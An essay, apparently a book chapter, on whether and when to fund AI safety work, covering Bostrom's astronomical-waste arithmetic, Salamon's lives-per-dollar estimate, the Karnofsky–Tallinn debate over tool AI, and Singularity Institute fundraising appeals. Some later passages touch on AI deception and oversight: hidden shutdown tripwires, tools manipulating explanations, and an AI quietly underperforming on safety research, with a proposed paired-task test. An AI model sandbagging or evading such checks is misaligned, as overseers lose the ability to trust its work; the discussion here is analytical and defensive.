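The arguments about warning, lead time and careless rivals all depend on guesses about how AI will develop. Supporters of early work also had an argument that seemed to need fewer guesses. If advanced AI could end humanity's future, even a small or distant chance of that might justify paying for safety work immediately. Good had reasoned this way in 1970 without saying how much was at stake, which Bostrom later tried to estimate.

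### Lives lost by delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if an advanced civilization settled the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it has 10¹³ stars, each able to power a computer performing 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so these computers could simulate 10³⁸ people at once. If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second. Bostrom also made an estimate without simulated people, in which 10¹⁰ biological humans live around each star and a second's delay still means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

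Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed, even though by these numbers bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any other charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people could realistically delay technology by only years or decades, so whether humanity settles the galaxies matters far more than when. For a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, he wrote, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

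A short reconstruction shows where this exchange rate comes from. Let p be the chance that humanity eventually settles the galaxies and T the number of years it could then use them. A delay of D years costs p × D in expected years of use, and raising p by one percentage point gains 0.01 × T. The two are equal when

D = 0.01 × T/p.

If T is a billion years and p is close to 1, D is 10 million years. At the same rate, delaying advanced AI by ten years is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in 100 million. The 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky gave in 2000 as a reason to hurry hardly affect this calculation.

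Bostrom made an exception for people who care only about those who are alive already or will exist anyway. If none of them will live to see the galaxies settled, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of six billion people. He thought this a disaster roughly the size of world poverty or disease. But he also thought it overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance to a breakthrough within current lifetimes, such as a cure for ageing. Living people might then gain billions of years, but only if the technology arrived before they died, so someone with this view has to balance safety against speed.

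The two views differ greatly. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 9% of six billion people would die in ten years. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, a ten-year delay would have to raise it to about 88% to be worthwhile for the people already alive. The date also matters a great deal to them, because a perfectly safe AI in 2150 would arrive too late for almost everyone alive in 2003.

### No second attempt

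In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave another reason to act before a disaster. People learned to cope with dangerous animals, epidemics, wars and car accidents by trial and error, because these happened many times and left survivors. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody able to do better next time, so people have to foresee it.

In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, the opening talk of the 2009 Singularity Summit, Salamon applied this to AI. She said its designers would have to get it right the first time. She also said nobody knew what year it would arrive, but she urged people to think about the problem "now" because events might move fast once machines could design smarter machines.

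This rules out waiting for the catastrophe itself, but people could still learn from small accidents or weaker AI systems, unless there is a hard takeoff or weak systems fail differently from strong ones.

Having no second attempt is also a problem for anyone writing a safety theory early. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them along the way. He imagined that the Institute had built a superintelligent AI based on a theory that it believed was airtight and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He had no tight argument for that figure, but he quoted Dai's comparison with flawed security proofs in cryptography.

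### What the stakes leave out

Suppose a donor can pay for a year of safety research either now or in ten years. Let V be the value of avoiding a catastrophe, a the amount by which research now would lower its probability, and b the amount by which later research would. The two choices are worth V × a and V × b. V multiplies both, so it doesn't affect which is larger. If a is one in a million and b is two in a million, waiting is worth twice as much, whether V is seven billion lives or 10³⁸.

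Bostrom's figures can show that a slight reduction in existential risk is worth more than large benefits of other kinds, but not that research in 2010 was better than research in 2020, or that money was better spent on the risk from AI than on the risk from engineered diseases. Very large stakes do justify spending more in total, and someone with a bigger budget may well spend more in both years. But a donor with $1,000 still has to choose when to spend it and on which risk.

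The missing quantity is how much present work changes the outcome, which depends partly on the date. The economist Jones (2025) included both in an estimate that counts only existing lives. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. If the catastrophe would come within two decades, this could justify spending 5% of national income each year, depending on how effective the spending is. By the same rough arithmetic, a 1% risk spread over a century would justify only about 1% a year.

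### Eight lives per dollar

Salamon attempted a full calculation in the talk that closed the 2009 summit. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a LessWrong post inspired by the talk, lists her inputs:

| Input | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds AI, before humanity dies out in some other way | 80% | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% | 64% |
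| People manage to create safeguards | 40% | 26% |
| Current work is what saves us | 30% | 7.7% |

She rounded the result to 7%. The New Atlantis's sceptical report from the summit (2009) took this to be the chance of the world ending. The post's author explained that it was the chance of the current work saving the world, which is what the inputs imply.

Seven per cent of seven billion people is 490 million lives. Salamon then divided this among the people who might contribute. A commenter on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011) quoted the transcript: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." At eight lives per dollar, the whole programme would cost about $60 million. Salamon also estimated 800 lives for half a day of work, which implies about 1,200 working years in total.

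Salamon warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications. She said people should recalculate more carefully if the stakes might be high. But she also called the bargain robust, because assuming a slower takeoff might make it only about ten times worse. She later withdrew the claim of robustness and said her estimate had fallen but was still high.

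None of her inputs includes a date. The 80% is the chance that AI arrives *eventually*, so it is the same for 2030 and 2230. The date can affect only the last input, the 30% chance that current work is what saves us. If AI is two centuries away, later researchers will probably replace most of what people wrote in 2009, and 30% is much too high. But even at 0.03%, saving a life would cost about $125. GiveWell estimated in 2009 that VillageReach, a health charity it recommended, would save lives for under $1,000 each. With such a large margin, a supporter might not worry about whether AI was twenty years away or two hundred.

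However, the margin is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Dividing all the lives by all the money also gives an average, but a donor needs to know what the next $100 will do. If the programme needs $60 million and will never raise more than $5 million, the next $100 may achieve almost nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly wrote that he cared more about the marginal difference his own actions could make than about the overall chance of survival.

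The post's author suggested that the work might do harm. He thought the Institute was studying "conceptually clean" AI, but he gave only a 20% chance that intelligence is clean in this way, and a 60% chance that it is messy and has to be developed partly by experiment. If researchers discouraged all work on messy AI, they might help in the first case but leave nobody working on the safety of messy AI in the second. Salamon's calculation includes a chance that current work fails, but no chance that it makes things worse.

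### A hundred research papers

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a LessWrong post written after a workshop called Rationality Minicamp, used a different model. One researcher, chosen at random, has the crucial idea that makes AI possible, and humanity survives only if that person takes safety seriously. The post put the risk from AI at 10%. It assumed that a hundred good papers on safety, at $100,000 each, would persuade 30% of researchers. Each dollar then lowers the risk by

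0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹.

Multiplying that by seven billion people gives 21 lives per dollar. The post gives the answer as "a little over two", apparently because of an arithmetic error. Its author distrusted such a large number and looked for another factor of a thousand that would reduce it to something ordinary, but could not find one.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that concern about safety does not enable anyone to build a safe AI. The researcher might have to abandon a promising design and start again on a harder problem, and retiring would only gain time. Another commenter thought that choosing the winner at random ignored the advantage careless projects have in a race, and that many of the same assumptions would also exaggerate an Institute team's chances of building a Friendly AI.

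These objections might well account for the missing factor. If the papers persuade 3% of researchers instead of 30%, only a tenth of those persuaded can make their AI safe, and only a tenth of that group finish before a careless rival, the benefit falls a thousandfold and the cost per life rises to about $48. That would still be very cheap, but three more tenfold errors would raise the cost to $48,000.

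*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a later estimate covering existential risks in general, shows how much the answer can change with inputs that look reasonable. It assumes a 1% chance of extinction over a century, which spending $1 billion every year would lower to 0.99%. Counting only people already alive, each year of life saved costs $9,200 on average. Salamon's eight lives per dollar come to 260 years of life per dollar if each person saved gains 32.5 years, the average in the later paper. That is over two million times as many years per dollar as the later paper estimates. Both calculations have between seven and eight billion lives at stake, so nearly all of the difference comes from their assumptions about how likely catastrophe is and how much money can reduce that risk.

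### Pascal's mugging

If a big enough payoff can make up for any improbability, the same reasoning can justify almost anything. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but if he names a large enough number, the expected loss from refusing exceeds five dollars. Bostrom turned the idea into a dialogue in 2009, and *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues it. The mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for his wallet. If Pascal thinks the mugger has a one in a quadrillion chance of keeping his word, handing over the wallet gains him 1,000 expected days.

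Supporters of the Institute often told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that even a tiny probability of success made it a good investment. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging. In an earlier post, which *My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates* summarises, he had argued that donors should prefer well-grounded estimates to shaky ones and adjust every estimate for what they already know about how much good charities usually do.

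A simplified example with invented numbers shows how strong the adjustment can be. Suppose a donor's beliefs about charities form a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 unit of good per dollar. If an estimate of x has a standard error of e, the adjusted estimate is x ÷ (1 + e²). A careful estimate of 2, with an error of 1, becomes 1. A rough estimate of 1,000, with an error of 1,000, becomes about 0.001, so the charity that looked 500 times better now looks 1,000 times worse.

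This adjustment depends mostly on the bell curve, which treats a charity a thousand times better than usual as practically impossible before anyone has looked at it. A donor who thinks that a few projects have enormous effects should adjust much less. One commenter who discussed Salamon's figure with a sceptic took this view, and said he could imagine many worlds in which small efforts had disproportionate results. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a direct reply to Karnofsky, describes his standard as robust evidence from several independent lines of inquiry. Salamon's calculation did not meet that standard, because it was a single chain of guesses and an error in any of them carried through to the answer.

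Karnofsky noted that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, two of the Institute's leaders, had also rejected the argument from tiny probabilities. In his account, they believed that people should support the Institute only if they thought it was a strong organization with strong arguments. The Institute's leaders also considered the danger substantial. Salamon's inputs give a 64% chance that AI arrives and would kill everyone if nobody created safeguards, far higher than the odds that a mugger is telling the truth.

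The chance of any one donor making the difference is still tiny, since on Salamon's figures a dollar lowers the risk by about one in a billion. But 600,000 people giving $100 each would lower it by the full seven percentage points, whereas handing over more wallets would not make the mugger's promise more believable. The important question is therefore how much everyone's efforts could achieve together. The sceptic who debated Salamon's figure guessed that even unlimited funding would lower existential risk by only about 1%, and he doubted that people could estimate such small probabilities reliably.

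This reply makes the Institute's case more respectable, but it also makes the date matter again. Anyone who relies on a substantial probability has to believe that present work has a fair chance of affecting the AI people eventually build, which is harder if that AI is two centuries away.

Karnofsky thought the Institute's case had bigger weaknesses than the date. He understood the Institute to be talking about AI within 20 to 100 years. He would have found the case strong if the only doubts had been about how soon AI would come, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people. On its blog, GiveWell (2010) had already published his view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. By 2012 he thought its work would most likely have no effect, and would increase the risk of extinction if it had any. If he was right,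 larger stakes would make a donation to the Institute worse.

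## Would it have been better to wait?

A donor who accepts the Institute's view of the stakes still has to choose between funding research now and funding it later. In a 2011 debate with Tallinn, Karnofsky argued that safety research done at that time would probably be wasted, because people would have far better tools for it before anyone built AGI. The two spoke by phone on 10 May, joined by Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and exchanged emails until 24 June. They later published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

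### Designing Facebook before the Internet

Tallinn thought the Institute's most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem. He also wanted the Institute to develop practical tools for making AGI safer. His example was a "tripwire", a mechanism that an AGI would not notice and that would automatically shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that nobody could say how valuable such tools were, because nobody knew when people would need them.

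Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his objection. He compared the Institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet, or before computers existed. Someone in 1930 might have guessed that people would one day keep up with their friends through machines, but not much about databases or web pages, so their designs would have been useless to the people who built Facebook. But the comparison leaves out the harm done by being late. Nobody would have died if Facebook had appeared ten years later, whereas Tallinn put the chance that an AGI disaster would kill everyone at 10% or more. He compared his position to having a terminal disease. Even if 2011 was not the ideal time to look for a cure, he thought doing nothing was much worse.

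Karnofsky's main argument was that, in any field, a person working with a computer would surpass unaided people before a computer could do so alone. This included the study of intelligence itself, so he expected that by the time AGI was close, people would have new tools for thinking about it that would make the Institute's work moot. For example, he suggested that an AI that could do only philosophy, but at a superhuman level, could quickly redo everything the Institute had done. Alternatively, a team using specialised AI might gain control of some very powerful technology and stop anyone else from building AGI.

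Karnofsky's argument implied that early theory would be redundant, but Amodei worried that it would be about the wrong thing. He thought discoveries at a company such as Google or Facebook might change people's whole idea of what an intelligent system is. He found the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that he thought they most likely "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". When Tallinn compared safety work to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite different from what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might even be the ones most likely to set it off. If he was right, the remedy was to see what real systems looked like.

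Tallinn replied that there was no guarantee the tools would come first, just as there was none that an asteroid wouldn't hit the Earth that afternoon, so they should talk about probabilities instead. He thought anyone confident that a better-equipped team would overtake the Institute needed a plausible account of where that team would come from, and the developers of specialised AI he had met were mostly unaware of the safety problem. He gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades. Because its arrival would have enormous and irreversible effects, he did not think people should wait for their abilities to improve.

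Karnofsky wrote that the 10% estimate did not sound unreasonable and was not a key point of disagreement. He had called AGI very far away, but he meant this "more in technology terms than in time terms". He expected many revolutionary but specialised AIs to arrive before AGI, even if AGI arrived within twenty years.

Two people can agree about the date of AGI and still disagree about whether to start work. Suppose both give it a 10% chance by 2031. If better tools make early theory redundant in nine out of ten of those cases, the theory can matter in only 1% of all cases. If they make it redundant in only half, it can matter in 5%. Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed about this fraction and about who had to defend it. Tallinn thought the Institute's work was worthwhile unless a long chain of claims about future AI turned out to be true, while Karnofsky thought it was worthwhile only if a different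 long chain was true. As Karnofsky pointed out, one can break any prediction into enough steps to make it sound unlikely, so counting the steps could not settle the disagreement.

### When waiting pays

People who wait finish sooner only if each year of delay removes, on average, more than a year of the work needed. Neither man stated this condition. If people start now, they finish in L years, where L is the lead time. If they wait d years, and better tools developed in the meantime remove s years of work, they finish in d + L − s years, which is less than L only if s is greater than d.

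Suppose that a safety theory would take forty years with present tools, and that better tools make research 5% faster every year. If a team has to keep the tools it starts with, waiting one year saves it almost two years of work. Further waiting lets it finish sooner until the task has shrunk to about twenty years. If the task would take only ten years with present tools, a year's delay saves about six months of work, so the team finishes later by waiting. On these assumptions, a long lead time is a reason to wait, although the Institute gave it as a reason to start early.

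But real teams can change their tools as they go, and this reverses the result:

| Plan | Year in which the theory is finished |
|---|---|
| Start now and keep the present tools | 40 |
| Wait 14 years and keep the tools of that date | 34 |
| Wait 14 years, then adopt better tools as they appear | 28 |
| Start now and adopt better tools as they appear | 22 |

A team that can change tools won't finish later because it started earlier, unless its early work misleads it. But the first fourteen years of work bring the finish forward by only about six years.

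Karnofsky expected a much larger improvement. Suppose that in year 20 a tool arrives that makes research a hundred times faster. A team that has done half of the forty-year task needs about ten more weeks to finish, and a team that has done nothing needs about twenty-one. The first team's twenty years of work saved less than three months, and a donor could have spent the money on something else. This is the strongest case for waiting, but it requires that the tool arrive before dangerous AI does and that people be able to trust the tool's answers.

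### Could a tool do the work?

Karnofsky made the argument more specific in his 2012 post explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Institute. He wrote that most software works out which action would score best and shows it to a person. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route but does not drive the car. He thought AGI would probably work this way too, because a programmer could leave out the instruction to act. People could see the reasoning of such a tool-AGI, and it would have no motive to deceive them. They could use it to study Friendly AI and to safely test a goal before giving it to any AI that acted on its own. He thought this would probably make all earlier theory on the subject moot.

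He also suggested that friendliness might arise without a separate theory. Programmers could judge the intelligence of IBM's question-answering system Watson only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. If "intelligent" in practice means "does what seems good to the programmer", people will build intelligence and friendliness together. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. Amodei had suspected something similar the year before.

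Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered that such a tool would need much the same theory as an agent. Suppose it recommends a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People can't check how the protein will fold, so they have to take the answer on faith. If programmers then require answers that people find understandable, the tool has to choose its explanations by their effect on people, and somebody has to specify which effects count as understanding and which as manipulation.

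In the comments, Karnofsky described a procedure in which people would have the AI calculate and print a plan, question the AI about the consequences, and change its goal whenever the plan looked destructive. They would automate more of the process only after a long run of safe and desirable plans. He claimed this was better than developing a theory before any working AGI existed, because it relied on experiment. His example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its future sensations by combining a huge number of programs, and that nobody can tell what any of those programs represents. Its goals, too, can refer only to its sensations. Nobody yet knew how to write a goal about the outside world for such a system, even with unlimited computing power, so the person questioning it would have nothing readable to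 inspect.

Yudkowsky made a better argument about the philosopher AI. Programmers can write a chess program that beats them because they know exactly what counts as winning. Nobody has such an exact account of what makes a philosophical answer correct, and anyone who had one would have solved much of the Friendly AI problem. Yudkowsky did not call such an AI impossible, since human philosophers make progress. But his reply shows that some of the tools Karnofsky was counting on would depend on the early work they were supposed to replace. The argument is much weaker against tools whose output people can check, such as a program that finds proofs or runs experiments.

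Muehlhauser (2012), the Institute's director, was more conciliatory. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he agreed that a Friendly AI team might well use tool AI in its research if it found a safe way. He denied that the team would spend decades on one approach without checking whether later developments had made it obsolete. Part of its job, he said, was to become expert in which kinds of research would still be relevant. This answers the charge of stubbornness, but if the future is as hard to foresee as Karnofsky and Amodei thought, it isn't clear how anyone could acquire that expertise.

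Muehlhauser gave four reasons not to wait until people knew what kind of AI was coming. The core problems might take a long time to solve, AI might be near, and the transition to machines that outperform people might be surprisingly fast. He also thought companies had strong economic incentives to build AI, but not to consider its risks to society. Karnofsky had already granted that AI might be near. The point about incentives was more damaging to his argument, because somebody has to choose to use the better tools for safety, and companies might use them to build AI faster.

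### Learning from early systems

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to keep building AI and leave the theory for later. In 2008 the Singularity Institute had helped pay for the start of OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and for a time he held the title of director of research there. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, responded to people who had written on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail before it killed everyone. The "scary idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably cause human extinction.

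Goertzel agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity, but he had seen no clear argument that it probably would. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. He suspected that a machine with realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable to be highly intelligent, and he thought the idea of "safety" was too vague and changeable to turn into a formula.

He proposed that researchers build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot maids. The researchers would study the systems' behavior, paying as much attention to their ethics as to their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide what to do with far better knowledge than it had in 2010. It might build a superhuman AI, stop development because of the risks, or build a limited "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous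 technologies.

Unlike Karnofsky's plan, in which donors keep their money in the bank, this one may bring AGI closer, because researchers would build early AGI systems. If the experiments shorten the safety work by three years but bring AGI forward by five, people have two years less to finish that work. Goertzel thought people would not halt technological progress whatever he did, so he probably considered this loss small.

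His plan also requires the early systems to stay under control. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He worried more that malicious people would misuse the early systems, or use them to build a superhuman AI in a hurry.

The experiments could mislead people even without a takeoff. In the 2011 call, Tallinn cited Bostrom's remark that making a dumb AI smarter makes it safer, while making a smart one smarter makes it more dangerous. If a robot maid broke fewer plates each year, its owners would trust it more, and they might trust it most just before that trust stopped being justified. Goertzel did not explain how researchers would recognise that point. But the Institute's theorists were no better placed, because they also had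 to reason about machines much more intelligent than any they had seen, and they had no early systems to check their reasoning against.

### Which work is best done early?

Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of work suggests that whether to start or wait depends on the kind of work. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. Even if she has picked the right risk, she might later find that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Later tools might also have made her work easier, which is Karnofsky's objection.

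Money, political influence and committed supporters are much less exposed to these risks, since people can redirect them once they understand the problem better, and they also grow. Ord thought an hour spent early on attracting people to the cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grew too fast might lose its values or collapse. The best advice to a supporter might therefore change over the decades, from recruiting people and working out what the cause should aim for, to building up flexible resources, and only later to doing specialised technical research.

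On this analysis, Tallinn ranked the priorities of 2011 in the wrong order. When Karnofsky asked whether he would rather see the Institute raise awareness or develop tools, he answered that tools were clearly more valuable. A finished tripwire would be worth more than a lecture about the need for one, but a tripwire designed for an unknown machine is likely to go out of date. Someone persuaded by the lecture can still learn whatever the real machine requires. Tallinn was himself an example, since the Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

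After finishing the essay, Ord added a colleague's argument for doing some technical research early. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its safety by then, so each extra year of work will make more difference than it would in a large, mature field. He thought this effect could be large. Karnofsky's objection is also weakest if AI arrives soon, because better tools will have had less time to appear.

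### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell's search for more speculative causes. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he now advocated funding work on the risks of advanced AI, after having been sceptical of it. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a longer personal account, sets out his reasons.

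The most important reason was that he had changed his mind about why experts were silent. In 2012 he had assumed that a subject this important must have experts somewhere, and that their silence meant they had strong arguments against the Institute. His best guess was that the distinction between tools and agents was one of those arguments. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss it.

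When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or condemn it. Instead, it received a lot of favourable attention. The criticisms he read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own about tools. He concluded that the experts he had been waiting for did not exist in any academic field, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the Institute's staff.

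Karnofsky had also learned more about the methods that were producing the most exciting results. Deep neural networks are extremely hard to interpret, so a tool built from one might not be able to show people its reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had recognised both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He still saw some potential in the tool approach.

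These changes weaken Karnofsky's 2012 argument considerably, but they do less damage to the one he gave Tallinn in 2011. None of his reasons for changing his mind was that early theory would survive the arrival of better tools. He thought he had been persuaded by evidence he did not have in 2011, not by finding a mistake in his logic. Someone who waited until 2015 to begin technical research would have known much more about the kind of AI companies were going to build, as Amodei had predicted. But Karnofsky was able to change his mind partly because other people had not waited. Bostrom's book had much the same message as the Institute's earlier arguments, stated more clearly and carefully. Karnofsky wrote that he hoped to recognise such a cause faster next time.

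### AI systems as safety researchers

Karnofsky's prediction that AI would help with research before it could replace researchers has largely come true. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a benchmark that asks an AI to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported an experiment in which Anthropic compared the next step chosen by its model Claude with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The Next Web also reported measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showing that the length of tasks AI could reliably finish alone was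 doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

That is rapid progress, but the tools arrived late for anyone who had been waiting since 2011. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. If safety theory sped up by the same amount, a task that would once have taken twenty years would still take more than ten. Someone who waited fifteen years for these tools would have saved less than ten years of work, and so would finish later than if they had started in 2011. Waiting could have led to an earlier finish only if the task would have taken more than thirty years without the tools.

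This is a rough test. It counts only the help that AI gives, not everything else that people learned about AI between 2011 and 2026. Research at an AI company may also speed up by more or less than safety theory does. And the answer could soon change. If AI makes research ten times faster in 2031, a task that would have taken twenty years with the tools of 2011 will take two. People who waited until 2031 to start would then do eighteen fewer years of work and finish only two years later than those who started in 2011 and used the tools of that time throughout.

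Faster research is less helpful to safety if AI development speeds up as well. Suppose safety work needs ten more years and dangerous AI is ten years away. If new tools double the speed of both, each takes five years and safety work gains no lead. People who wait for better tools are relying on them to help safety research more than they help other AI research.

They are also relying on the tools to do the work properly. If an AI system did worse work on safety research than on other research, and this wasn't apparent, people would believe the theory was further along than it was. They might find out only after somebody had relied on it.

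In 2012 Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery from a tool. But an AI that completes long tasks on its own is not a tool in his sense, and Anthropic already uses its most capable models extensively in research. Anyone who hands safety research to such systems needs a way to tell whether they are doing it properly. Finding one requires some safety research before the handover, as Yudkowsky had argued about the philosopher AI.

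Checking would also require the kind of experiment that Goertzel and Karnofsky favoured. Researchers could give a working system pairs of similar tasks, describe one task in each pair as safety research, and see whether the system did worse on those. Nobody could have run this test in 2011 because no such system existed. A bad result would give researchers a specific failure to explain, though it would not show them how to fix it.

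Amodei's doubt has turned out to be partly right. Companies usually build AI by training neural networks and trying to shape their behaviour. The case the Institute studied most was a machine that is given a written goal and rewrites its own code while preserving that goal. But a trained network could still acquire motives that its makers did not intend, which Friendly AI aimed to prevent. The Institute's picture may also become more accurate as AI takes over more of its own development. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying that whether people could solve the alignment problem if AI fully built its own successors is "something we are least certain about". Rare faults could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control.

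Karnofsky's argument also requires a long enough interval between when useful research tools arrive and when AI becomes too powerful to correct. He thought of this interval in terms of technological progress, but safety work takes calendar time. If the tasks that AI can finish alone keep doubling in length every four months, they will be eight times as long after a year, and the interval may be short. People who had waited for the tools would then have to learn the subject, use the tools and check the results before the interval ended.

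## How did beliefs about timing shape appeals for money?

At first, advocates of early work based the amount of money they asked for on when they thought the work had to be finished. In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 on hand so that the project could last three years. He thought a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity if they had unlimited time, but he wanted to finish before nanotechnology led to war, which required a much bigger organization. He estimated that the programmers could do what was needed "given indefinite time" with about $10 million, and that with $100 million to $1 billion they might also do it in time. Someone who accepted the plan but expected nanotechnology in 2060 could have thought a tenth of that money enough.

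The deadline also affected whom he asked. He rejected venture capital partly because it was slow, and wrote that by the time a company had gone public the planet would probably have "fried". Foundations might pay for the early stages, but they usually tie their grants to particular projects. He hoped the Singularity would become the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's millionaires, and that one of them would be rich enough to solve the Institute's funding problems. He did not count on small gifts, because even charities that ask for them typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors. In his message announcing the plan, *SITE* (2000), he wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

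Yudkowsky was right about where the money would come from but far too hopeful about the amount. *SIAI* (2011) describes how an outsider went through the Institute's tax filings expecting to find many small donors, and found that a few people gave most of the money. In 2007 Peter Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra gave $323,000 between them. According to an interview published by Karnofsky (2011), the Institute was spending about $500,000 a year by then, and Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had raised over the previous year. That was roughly the budget Yudkowsky had thought right for running one or two projects.

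### Appeals without a date

By April 2004 the Singularity Institute's website placed the Singularity "in the next few years or decades", in a passage quoted in the blog post *The Singularity Institute*. Almost any date in the first half of the century would fit that. The website also said the Institute was devoted solely to creating the Singularity, although Yudkowsky had decided by the end of 2002 that creating it without a safety theory would be a disaster. The Institute's 2011 strategic plan gave its purpose as making sure that advanced machine intelligence benefits society, and attached no date to it.

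The Institute then appealed to its supporters three times in about a year. It ran the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* over the winter of 2010–11, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) a few months later, and an end-of-year drive that Louie Helm (2011) advertised in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. It ran another matched drive, for $115,000, in the winter of 2012. The table compares these appeals with earlier and later ones. The 2004 figure comes from *Singularity Institute* (2011), a repost of the Wikipedia article.

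| Appeal | Sum sought | When AI would come | What the money was for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of 1999–2000 | About $100,000 to start, $300,000 for three years | Target of 2010, preferably 2005 | Two programmers, one of them Yudkowsky | The Institute opened in July 2000 |
| Summer 2004 | — | "Next few years or decades" (website) | A fellowship | $35,000 in three months |
| Winter 2010–11 | $125,000, matched | "This century" | Research, visiting fellows, the Singularity Summit, public education | Nearly $94,000 partway through; a donor later called it a success |
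| Summer 2011 | $125,000, matched | No date; "steady progress" | Research and the next Summit | — |
| End of 2011 | $100,000 | "This century" | The Summit, a new website, more research associates, a list of open problems | 20% filled when Helm wrote |
| End of 2025 | $6 million, including a $1.6 million match | No date; the "next few years" as a window | Public communication, work on government policy, reserves | Just over $1.8 million, plus the match |

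Jaan Tallinn wrote for the winter fundraising drive that machines would replace people as the most intelligent species "this century", and that people had "only one shot" at getting the transition right. The Institute used his words again at the end of 2011. "This century" was broad enough that a supporter who expected AI in 2025 and another who expected it in 2090 could both agree with him. Having only one chance also doesn't show how early the safety work has to start.

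In the summer, the Institute instead pointed to IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February, as a clear sign of steady progress. Its readers immediately disagreed about whether it was. One thought Watson might be the year's best achievement in specialised AI. Another objected that Watson had failed a question about a city's airports, even though it had the necessary facts, because it could not invent a method for answering it. Even impressed readers could not tell from Watson how much more progress was needed.

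Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave a reason to donate that did not depend on a forecast. In a statement that the Institute used in its summer appeal, he said that an investor should always ask where "a small amount" can "make a big difference", and he called supporting the Institute "very leveraged" philanthropy. Salamon's 2009 estimate of eight lives per dollar had expressed a similar idea in numbers. At the Institute's rate of spending in early 2011, a $1,000 gift and its match would pay for about a day and a half of its work, though the value of the gift depended on how useful that work was.

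Leverage depends partly on timing, although Thiel did not say so. A small gift usually makes the most difference while few other people are giving, so a donor who expects the field to grow has a reason to give early, though not specifically by 31 August, when the summer match ended.

### Urgency about AI and urgency about the gift

The precise dates in these appeals were all deadlines for donors: 20 January, 31 August and the end of the tax year. These deadlines did not depend on when people expected AI to arrive.

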